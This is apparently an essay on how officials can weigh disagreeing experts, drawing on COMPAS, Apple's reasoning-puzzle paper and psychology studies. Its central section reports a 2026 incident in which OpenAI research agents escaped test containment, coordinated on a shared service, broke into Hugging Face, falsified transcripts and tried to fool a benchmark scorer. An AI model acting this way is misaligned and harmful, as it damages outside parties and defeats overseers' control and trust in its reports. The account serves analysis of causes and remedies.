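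The dispute also left open whether police were quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct. If they were, the 51 percent figure would exaggerate the difference in behavior, because court records show only who was caught. Both sides' measures depend on those records. Criminologists can investigate whether arrests differed in this way, but no further analysis of COMPAS could show which kind of fairness the law should require.

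The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy in 2016 when it upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Two years later the company, which now does business as equivant, defended the tool again after a journal article described it as using 137 inputs. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of those items concern defendants' needs and do not affect the risk score. The company could settle this factual dispute by letting an outsider inspect the formula.

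### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that the leading "reasoning models," which write out long workings before answering, fail completely once a problem becomes hard enough. They avoided standard mathematics tests because models may have seen the questions in training. Instead, they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, and a program checked every move.

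In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more disks their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

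The paper attracted wide press coverage. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, promoted it in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an article in Communications of the ACM, though he conceded that many people also fail with eight disks. An official could have taken the finding as a reason to delay rules for advanced AI.

### The flawed reply

Within days, a short reply by Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was circulating widely. Lawsen credited Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He argued that the models had hit limits on how much they could write, that Apple's scoring program counted abbreviated answers as failures, and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a program that would print the solution to the 15-disk puzzle, most of the answers were correct.

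The argument about output limits was weak. Lawsen first assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which put the limit at about seven disks, close to where Apple saw the collapse. Lawsen's corrected version, at 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each move, put the limit at 12 or 13 disks. The eight-disk solution needs about 2,550 tokens, or 4 percent of the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Lawsen also admitted that the 15-disk test had too few trials to provide much statistical evidence.

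Lawsen then said the paper had been a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that an actual researcher had told him they regularly review conference submissions of about the same quality. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used the errors to dismiss the whole reply.

An official who judged the two papers by their authors would have agreed with Marcus, even though the objection to the River Crossing puzzles was correct. Professional researchers wrote Apple's paper. The reply was a joke, and its main author was an AI model built by a company whose model had done badly in Apple's test.

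### How a novice could have checked the river puzzle

In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple used a three-person boat in every puzzle with four or more pairs.

According to a known mathematical result, a boat that holds two people can take at most three pairs across, a boat that holds three can take at most five, and a boat that holds four or more can take any number. Yet Apple had tested models on six or more pairs with a three-person boat and marked them wrong for not finding a solution.

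A legislative aide could have verified this without knowing the theorem. Six pairs make twelve people, and each person and the boat can be on either bank, so there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible arrangements. A short program can start with everyone on the left bank, follow every legal crossing, and check whether everyone can ever reach the right bank. The aide could ask two programmers to write it separately, then compare their results.

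An even simpler test would have been to ask Apple's researchers for a solution. If they had produced one, anyone could have checked it with twelve labeled coins. Neither test requires an opinion on whether machines can reason or whether Lawsen is a serious critic.

Shojaee and colleagues later removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They maintained that their main finding was unaffected because most models were already failing River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They were right that the error did not affect the other puzzles. The check found a mistake in one of Apple's four tests, but it could not show why models failed at the Tower of Hanoi.

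### What later tests found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council repeated both disputed tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the model only solvable River Crossing puzzles. It solved them with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, and struggled mainly with four or five pairs when the boat held three. Apple's result for three pairs therefore did not hold for every reasoning model.

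The Hanoi result held up better. The Spanish team asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, to rule out answer length as the cause, and it still failed at about eight disks and above. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. Output limits therefore explain little of Apple's Hanoi result.

A model's accuracy can also appear to collapse suddenly on larger puzzles even if its error rate per move stays the same. If it gets each move right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will solve the five-disk puzzle 73 percent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8 percent of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle about three times in 100,000.

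*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested a more refined version of this idea on three models, using eight repetitive tasks and about 200,000 prompts. The data did not fit well with the assumption that errors are independent. They fit better with the assumption that small errors build up as the text gets longer and produce a wrong answer once they pass a threshold. Raju and Netrapalli present this as an alternative to Apple's "collapse of reasoning," though their formula failed on one task until they modified the task. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

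Accumulated error may not be the whole explanation. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. If length alone mattered, the first mistake should come at about the same move in both.

Newer models have shown the same pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on easy versions but fell as the puzzles got harder, often by more than 50 percent. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of following a procedure. But by their own calculation, accuracy would also drop sharply for a model with a small chance of error at each step, so the drop alone cannot show which explanation is right. These results may not apply to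 the stronger models released since.

Engineers can already get around the problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a 2025 system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system made several separate calls to a model for each move and had them vote on the answer. A model that can run code can write a program to solve the puzzle instead of writing out the moves.

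Apple's researchers and their critics still disagree about whether solving a puzzle with a program counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues compare it to using software in an exam on solving integrals by hand. Lawrence Chan of METR, quoted by The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model without letting it use the tools that ordinary chatbots have.

An official can use the results without settling that argument. Tests that let a model use tools are the better guide to what an AI agent could do, because agents have tools. Apple's test is more relevant when a model has to carry out a long series of steps with no check for mistakes.

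## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and its rival explanations

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Most of the evidence about why the agents acted as they did also belonged to OpenAI, so outsiders could check almost nothing themselves. In the earlier disputes, ProPublica and Northpointe had worked from the same court records, and anyone who could write a short program could have checked Apple's river puzzles.

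### From the first notes to the Senate hearing

The first signs appeared in May, during training, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On May 12, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on a software service that many agents shared, asking others to upload the file. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet from runs that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but the runs continued.

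On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. They saw that agents were exchanging messages through the shared service, and advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4. A day later, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The company took it down, closed the gaps it knew of, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

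The agents were back on the internet by July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face and copied private code and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out what the attack meant for OpenAI's data. After another internal alarm on July 19, OpenAI's investigators linked the two cases, and on July 21 the company announced that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI shut down the last known copy of the research models on July 29.

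Outsiders pressed for details from the start. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions while the company was still reviewing the incident. OpenAI's researchers described the incident at a security conference on August 5, and the company published its 37-page report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day.

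Congress took up the matter in September. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the behavior. Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30, a day before OpenAI's deadline to answer his questions. Liu reports that Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify, so the senators questioned experts without hearing from him.

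Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. METR's Chris Painter called for more public disclosure about advanced models and incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Painter wrote in his testimony that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The day before, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed a lawsuit seeking a court order that would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. The suit asks for no damages, and OpenAI says it has no merit.

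### OpenAI's case for misalignment

OpenAI says it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It bases this conclusion on the training records of the internal research model that led the attack. OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward in a way the designers did not intend.

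OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a high reward, which strengthened the behavior. OpenAI searched its records after the incident and found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorized messaging between agents had also become more common.

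The difficulty of ExploitGym's tasks put a second pressure on the agents. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the model rarely gave up. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

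These findings show that training rewarded conduct like that seen in July, but not how much of the break-in that training explains. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part in a smaller role, so the setting in which the models worked probably mattered too.

OpenAI later ran an experiment that comes close to a "but for" test. It measured how often a model tries to break into systems outside its task during ExploitGym, first with the bare instructions that researchers use and then with the instructions and software that customers get. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold in the customer setting. The result, which OpenAI calls preliminary, supports both the explanation that the model had this tendency and the explanation that OpenAI already had safeguards that would mostly have suppressed it.

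A hundredfold drop in the number of agents who would join an attack might still have been too little. If 700 would join without the safeguards, seven still would with them, and the July message board started with one agent's request for help.

### Weak containment, or a system that did as it was told

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks talk of misalignment distracts from OpenAI's failures. She says basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. She also says OpenAI finds it convenient to attribute intentions to its models, because this excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. Klonick (2026) similarly argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

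The record strongly supports the containment explanation. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to the shared service, so they could start the message board in May without hacking. The service itself could reach the internet. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it cut its test environments off from outside networks and later removed the service from them. Stricter containment was therefore possible, although it slowed the company's research.

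In its defense, OpenAI points out that the agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws. This can excuse the failure of one barrier, but it does not explain why there were so few other safeguards behind it. OpenAI's own report concludes that no company should assume any single control will hold. Khlaaf's word "perfectly" is harder to support, since the agents found several such flaws and might have found others.

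Other security specialists see no malfunction in the model. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, said it did what OpenAI asked, and Mogull took the same view. OpenAI told its agents to hack, left off the protections that normally restrain them, and set some tasks that may have been impossible.

OpenAI quotes written reasoning from the agents that counts against this account. One agent wrote that its instructions were to "exploit target, not external HF" (Hugging Face). It paused until another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then went ahead. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the break-in unethical. So at least some of the agents could tell the assigned task from the attack.

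Nobody outside OpenAI can fully check whether the agents did as they were told, because the company has not published the prompt, the written instructions it gave them. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use unchanged or rewrite. If OpenAI's prompt told the agents to stay inside the test environment, the claim that they did as they were told is false. If it set no limits, Stamos and Woodward have a better case.

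### What managers knew

Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between May 26, when OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs, and July 29, when the company shut down the last copy of the model. In their longer report, published at Princeton University, they treat the incident as a case of "AI model hazards," by which they mean ordinary safeguard failures for which a company can be held legally responsible. They argue that nothing in the record shows the agents were beyond OpenAI's control.

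Their best evidence is an admission OpenAI made against its own interest: with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, adds that OpenAI employees came forward after the incident with other worrying cases, and that one told *TIME* such incidents had been "happening for a while."

What OpenAI's leaders knew is less clear. The company says that those who handled the July 5 alarm did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. But on June 27, its own responders had connected that day's alarm to a message board. Either the information never reached the leaders or they did not understand it. A court may treat a manager who never received a warning very differently from one who read it and carried on.

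Nguyen and colleagues also report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. NPR published the researchers' first interview since their dismissal on October 23. The firing doesn't establish whether their warnings were correct, and former employees may resent the company. But an investigator would want their testimony because they may know how the company handled warnings and no longer depend on it for a salary.

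No outsider has examined this explanation closely. OpenAI's report covers technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of such warnings to a separate review. METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to investigate it.

### The outside investigators and their terms

The most detailed independent evidence comes from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. They describe their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published on its site.

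The three spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned a two-day visit but invited them back after they questioned how it had put the data together, and again after they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the July message board.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warning signs in May. It also excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and the company let them publish 30. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important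 to their conclusions, except where they note it.

METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. The investigators also say they knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

Three people could not read 1,300 extremely long transcripts in six days, which would have meant about 72 a day each, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also made some mistakes in their own reading. They first took the label "PHASEONE" for a phase of the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

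The report is most reliable on what agents did and wrote between July 7 and 13, which is what the investigators studied. Its counts are estimates, and it does not cover the May warnings or the managers' decisions.

### What the agents were looking for

News reports commonly described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research reached a different conclusion.

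In each ExploitGym task, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program and bring back a piece of data, the "flag," as proof. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the weakness. But they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They then put most of their joint effort into making their cheating look legitimate. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

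OpenAI had not built the check the agents feared into its own version of the scorer, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. There might then have been no break-in, but OpenAI would have recorded inflated scores for its models' hacking ability. Regulators who sort models by test scores could have relied on those scores.

OpenAI's technical report still says that the agents looked for solutions online and tried to steal them from Hugging Face. The company's summary, published the same day, mentions that motive but also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. The two motives are compatible if some agents were looking for solutions on July 8 and 9 and the scorer became the main concern afterward.

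METR's account of the main motive has better support because it rests on what agents did as well as what they wrote. One agent acted as the chief coordinator, and Redwood Research reports that more than 15 percent of the tasks this coordinator assigned to others concerned ways to alter the agents' own transcripts. An agent that only wanted an answer key would have had little use for that work.

The finding changes which remedies look useful. Locking up answers more securely would have done little, since the agents already had them. Scorers and logs that agents cannot alter would help more, as would letting agents report that a task is impossible. The finding also weakens the claim that the model did what OpenAI asked, because an agent that disguises how it got its answer is hiding something from whoever set the task.

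METR and OpenAI also appear to disagree about the logs. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. Both can be right if the investigators received a different record from the one OpenAI's monitors read. An official should ask OpenAI to show that the two records differed, because any later inquiry will depend on the logs.

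### How the explanations fit together

The causes were also connected. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when its agents had a message board and unintended access to the internet. It believes that this improvised cooperation earned rewards in training and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. A containment failure that staff noticed in May but did not fix may therefore have helped produce the misaligned behavior that OpenAI now blames. If so, it makes little sense to look for a single cause in security, training or management.

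Each explanation also passes at least the weaker test for a contributing cause. If staff had stopped the test on June 27 and not restarted it, the July agents would not have been running. If each agent had used a separate service, the agents would have found it much harder to cooperate. Solvable tasks would have removed most of the reason to cheat, and a less persistent model might have given up.

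The explanations conflict mainly over responsibility. OpenAI stresses that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions. Nguyen and colleagues reply that people at OpenAI set the goals and the safeguards. Both statements are true, and OpenAI can be responsible for actions it did not direct, as an employer can be for an accident that nobody ordered.

The incident also points to more specific remedies. To address misalignment, OpenAI says it is already teaching models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. A law could require companies to test for this behavior before they give a model tools, even for internal use. Khlaaf's explanation supports an engineering standard for test environments, and inspectors could check compliance without having to explain why models misbehave.

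If the agents did as OpenAI told them, the remedy is to change the instructions. Human security testers normally work under written limits on which systems they may attack, and a regulator could require the same for AI agents. The management explanation supports liability, as well as rules on who must be told about an alarm and who can stop a test. OpenAI has adopted one such rule for itself, which expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, asks the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

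These remedies can be combined, and the facts support some of each. Containment is the most urgent because it would limit the damage whichever explanation of the model's behavior is right.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence in this case

Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts help an official with some parts of this dispute and fail on others.

The rivals' arguments are useful where a novice can check them against documents that both sides accept. Nguyen and colleagues' timeline lists 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the June 27 alarm, but METR counted them on a later board, between July 8 and 13. An aide could find this error in a few minutes, and it makes the June decision look more reckless than the record supports. Their main point, that OpenAI resumed testing after repeated warnings, still holds.

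The same method exposes a weakness in OpenAI's argument. The company attributes the misbehavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events." But its staff had seen unauthorized messages and internet access in May, and administrator control of the shared service in early July, so by July 7 it had good reason to expect more trouble. This kind of reasoning is much less useful for judging the claim that training produced the behavior, because outsiders cannot check the training records.

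Agreement among experts adds little here, because most commentators took their facts from OpenAI. Hugging Face is the important exception because it kept its own logs. In July it confirmed that stolen credentials in OpenAI's files matched ones it had already replaced, and that OpenAI's server name had appeared in its own investigation. Two companies with separate records thus agreed on who broke in. Hugging Face's logs cannot show why the agents did it. METR and OpenAI studied the agents' motives using the same transcripts, and OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

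Credentials and other appraisals by experts mostly show which part of the question each person can answer. Stamos and Woodward know computer security, so they are better qualified to judge the barriers than to judge the training. The METR and Redwood researchers study how models behave. Khlaaf has worked on safety inside OpenAI, though a former employee may not know how the company ran its tests in 2026. OpenAI also cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which helped validate key findings. But CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers, so its endorsement is weaker evidence than an independent appraisal.

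Every party has interests, and those interests can conflict. Blaming the model may help OpenAI in court, as its critics say, but it may also hurt the company, since customers do not want a model that breaks into other people's computers. A statement is more credible when it hurts the party making it, so OpenAI's account of the June 27 decision deserves more trust than its praise for its own monitoring. METR disclosed that it worried about future access, which is a reason to check whether its report softened any findings.

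Hugging Face has interests too. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defenses.

OpenAI calls this the first known case of its kind, so nobody has a long record of scored predictions about such attacks. The incident does provide a short record for OpenAI. In June, its staff judged that the test could safely continue, and in July the company judged that its repairs were good enough to resume. The second judgment proved wrong within a day or two. Officials should therefore ask for outside testing of OpenAI's new safeguards before relying on them. The record is much weaker evidence on whether the company is right about the causes, because diagnosing causes takes a different skill.

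### Tests that would separate the explanations

The evidence about the experts leaves many questions open, so an official would learn more from direct tests. Most of these tests require something only OpenAI has.

| Test | What the result would show | Who holds what is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the research model on ExploitGym without the 198 unsolved tasks, or let it report that a task is impossible | Whether impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat | OpenAI has the model; the benchmark's code is public |
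| Run a copy of the model saved early in its training under the same conditions | Whether later training produced the behavior | OpenAI |
| Publish the prompt, then repeat the test with an explicit ban on leaving the environment | Whether the agents did as they were told | OpenAI |
| Give each agent its own isolated service, and let outside specialists attack the setup | Whether ordinary containment would have held | OpenAI and the service's maker, JFrog |
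| Run the monitoring tools as they stood on July 7 over the July records | Whether OpenAI could have had a warning in time | OpenAI |
| Read staff messages from May to July and interview the responders, their managers and the dismissed researchers | Who knew what, and who could have stopped the tests | OpenAI and the people involved |

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But for its investigation, the company had improved its monitors at spotting the kinds of behavior seen in the incident, so they would naturally do well at detecting the same attack. The July 7 version is the relevant one for judging whether OpenAI was careless.

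Reruns would also need many agents, because only a small share of the original agents attacked. According to METR's report, OpenAI launched tens of thousands, so the 700 that attacked were probably less than 4 percent of them. If OpenAI launched 35,000, the share was 2 percent, and a laboratory that ran fifty independent agents would have a 36 percent chance of seeing no attack.

OpenAI has locked away the research model and its saved copies, which protects the public but also prevents anyone from repeating the experiment. A regulator could ask the company to reopen them in a facility with no outside connection and have outside researchers choose the tests.

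Policymakers can get some of the most useful evidence without running experiments. OpenAI could release the prompt in an afternoon, and investigators can demand the staff records. The Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Any of them could start by asking who decided on June 27 that the test did not have to stop, and whom that person told.

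## Experiments on how lay people and officials judge experts who disagree

Goldman's five kinds of evidence help only a novice who weighs them fairly. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether people do by showing them experts or policy data and varying one feature at a time. Most of these experiments involved members of the public and covered climate, medicine, economics or local services. A few involved politicians, and one of those was about AI.

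### Credentials and the reader's values

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), the legal scholar Dan Kahan, with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, showed about 1,500 American adults the credentials of fictional scientists. Each scientist had a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. The researchers randomly varied whether the scientist considered the risk from climate change, nuclear waste or laws on carrying concealed handguns to be high or low, then asked participants whether the scientist was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

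Participants saw the same credentials but judged the scientist's expertise very differently. When he called climate change an established danger, participants with individualistic values were more than 70 percentage points less likely than those with egalitarian values to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarians were more than 50 points less likely than the individualists to accept him.

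Some of this gap could come from sound reasoning. Suppose a reader thinks a scientist with these credentials is 80 percent likely to be a real expert, that real experts are right 90 percent of the time, and that pretenders are right half the time. If the reader is already 90 percent sure that climate change is dangerous, then by Bayes' rule a scientist who agrees is 87 percent likely to be a real expert, and one who disagrees is 59 percent likely. Someone equally sure of the opposite should reverse these ratings. A reader with no view on climate change should stay at 80 percent whatever the scientist concludes.

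It therefore matters where the reader's confidence in a view came from. If it came from political allies, the reader is using it to dismiss the people who could correct that view. An official who has not yet formed a view of an AI failure has no reason to judge a witness's qualifications by the witness's conclusion, and can guard against doing so by writing down an assessment of those qualifications before reading the testimony.

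Kahan and his colleagues also found that people with different values disagreed about what most scientists think. If people notice mainly the experts who share their outlook, they can honestly reach different conclusions about which view most experts hold.

All three topics had divided Americans for years, and participants judged scientists one at a time rather than comparing rivals. The effect may be weaker in a new dispute where people do not yet know which answer their side prefers.

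### Expertise, integrity and goodwill

When no political loyalty is at stake, people judge experts by sensible criteria. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) presents a questionnaire on how far people trust experts they meet online. In a first sample of 237 people, and again in a later check, the answers fell into three groups, which were expertise, integrity and benevolence (goodwill toward others). The first two resemble Anderson's tests of expertise and honesty.

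The same researchers then invented science bloggers and described them as high or low in expertise, integrity or goodwill. According to the test's manual, *Verfahrensdokumentation für METI* (2017), participants rated each quality highest or lowest when the blogger had been described as high or low in it. People can therefore judge the three qualities separately, rather than simply deciding that an expert is good or bad overall.

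This is a modest achievement because the researchers supplied the descriptions, whereas senators are not given reliable descriptions of a witness's integrity. The experiment therefore does not answer Levy's objection to Goldman that novices cannot tell who has the right qualities in a disputed case.

### The reasons people give for disagreement

When two experts disagree, a listener may decide that one is incompetent, that one is biased, or that the subject is too hard for anyone to be certain. A listener who suspects incompetence will look for better experts, and one who suspects bias will look for experts with less at stake. If the subject itself is uncertain, better experts won't remove the disagreement, and the sensible course is a policy that works whichever expert is right.

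*Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) studied these explanations with 342 American adults and 56 forecasts, on subjects ranging from the suicide rate to the value of the stock market. Each participant rated seven forecasts, one from each of seven fields, on how often experts disagree about the matter, how complex and random it is, and how competent, biased and candid the experts are. The researchers looked at which of the other ratings rose or fell with perceived disagreement across the 56 forecasts, and did not ask participants why experts disagree.

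| Participants | Forecasts on which they saw more disagreement were those where they also saw | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on reasoning tests | More complexity, more randomness and more bias | 46% |
| Lower scores on reasoning tests | Less competent experts | 11% |
| Said they knew something about the field | More bias | 25% |
| Said they knew little about the field | Less competent experts | 20% |

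In this study, people who said they knew the field were no more likely than others to score well on the reasoning tests, and they linked expert disagreement to bias rather than to the difficulty of the subject. This matters for officials because a legislator who has sat through several hearings on AI will probably claim some knowledge of it.

The evidence is correlational and comes from forecasts, and people may think differently about forecasts than about the causes of a past event. In the whole sample, 13 combinations of ratings explained the results about equally well. The clearer pattern appeared only after the researchers divided the participants into groups.

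In *Why do scientists disagree?*, Dieckmann and Johnson (2019) described a real dispute, over sea level rise, marijuana or dark matter, to 605 Americans. The participants rated 30 possible causes of scientific disagreement from 1 (never a cause) to 5 (almost always a cause). Average ratings for every type of cause and every dispute fell between 3.1 and 3.5, so people accepted nearly every explanation as at least sometimes true. Those who rated one type as likely tended to rate the others as likely too.

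Participants also treated a scientist's chance of money or promotion and a scientist's political values as a single kind of cause. Officials should keep the two apart, because an aide can check for payments and a committee can require witnesses to disclose them, while almost everyone has political values. Participants were slightly less inclined to blame interests and values for the dispute about dark matter (3.1) than for the one about sea levels (3.3), as one might expect where less money and politics are involved.

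In a second survey, of 373 people, Dieckmann and Johnson asked about disputes over dietary salt and nanotechnology. For salt, conservatives and people inclined to believe in conspiracies trusted science less, and people who trusted it less were more likely to attribute the dispute to scientists' interests. Knowing more scientific facts had little to do with whether people gave this explanation. But the measured traits together explained only 6 to 14 percent of the variation in the reasons people gave for the salt dispute. Both samples came from an online panel and were better educated than the national population.

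German participants were more careful about attributing disagreement to experts' interests. Dieckmann and Johnson recount that Eva Thomm, Rainer Bromme and colleagues asked highly educated Germans about disputes over medicine and climate change. The participants attributed the disputes mainly to the complexity of the subject and the way researchers had worked, and less to researchers' motives. They gave motives more weight when one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university.

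The Germans had learned who employed the scientists. The Americans who distrusted science suspected a motive without that information. Disagreement alone is poor evidence of bias, because experts with no stake in the answer also disagree when the evidence is weak. An official who suspects bias should first find out who pays each expert.

### One expert from each side

Journalists often quote one expert from each side of a question, and legislative committees often invite one from each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this misleads people even when they know exactly how many experts hold each view.

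In three similar studies, nearly 800 Americans estimated the overall critics' scores of ten unnamed films. Everyone saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed and negative. Some also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst, labeled as such. Five films had excellent reviews and five had divided ones.

The excerpts made the two kinds of film look only slightly more alike. In the first study, participants who saw only the counts placed the excellent films 35.4 points above the others on a 100-point scale, compared with 34.3 points for those who also read the excerpts. In the third, Koehler had participants rate each excerpt to ensure they read it, and the gap shrank from 35.1 points to 30.5. The excerpts had a much larger effect on participants' general impression of the critics, lowering average ratings of how far the critics agreed from 3.6 to 2.5 on Koehler's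 scale.

Koehler then used real answers from a panel of leading economists. Each of 393 participants considered one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two. For example, 93 percent accepted and 2 percent rejected the claim that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules. They were split on the other two. For example, 38 percent accepted and 36 percent rejected the claim that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

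Koehler asked participants how likely two economists chosen at random from the panel were to share an opinion, a question with a correct answer. For the carbon tax, the chance that both agree, both disagree or both are uncertain is 0.93² + 0.02² + 0.05², or 87 percent. For the minimum wage it is about 35 percent. Participants who also read a comment from each side distinguished less sharply between issues with a consensus and issues without one, mostly because the comments made the economists seem more divided on the consensus issues. These participants were also less willing to say that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

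The order of the comments also affected support for basing policy on the experts, which averaged 3.25 on a five-point scale when the comment in favor of the statement came first and 2.87 when the comment against it came first.

Koehler recruited people online for 25 cents each and avoided scientific topics and issues on which participants were likely to hold strong opinions. He also excluded participants from the film studies if they had barely distinguished good films from mediocre ones. His comments were only a sentence or two long, and he suspected that a video of two experts debating might distort perceptions more.

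To match the split among the economists on the carbon tax, organizers of a hearing would have to invite about 46 supporters for every opponent. Telling the audience what most experts think is easier, but Koehler's tables did that and did not remove the distortion. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes later work in which a statement emphasizing the consensus on climate change reduced the weight that readers gave to contrarians. Koehler also reports that Graham Dixon and colleagues, in work on vaccines and autism, found numbers more effective when shown with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

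None of these remedies can be used for a new AI failure until someone has counted how many experts hold each view. Before then, hearing two witnesses who disagree may lead an official to think the field is evenly split when nobody knows whether it is.

### Danish politicians reading performance data

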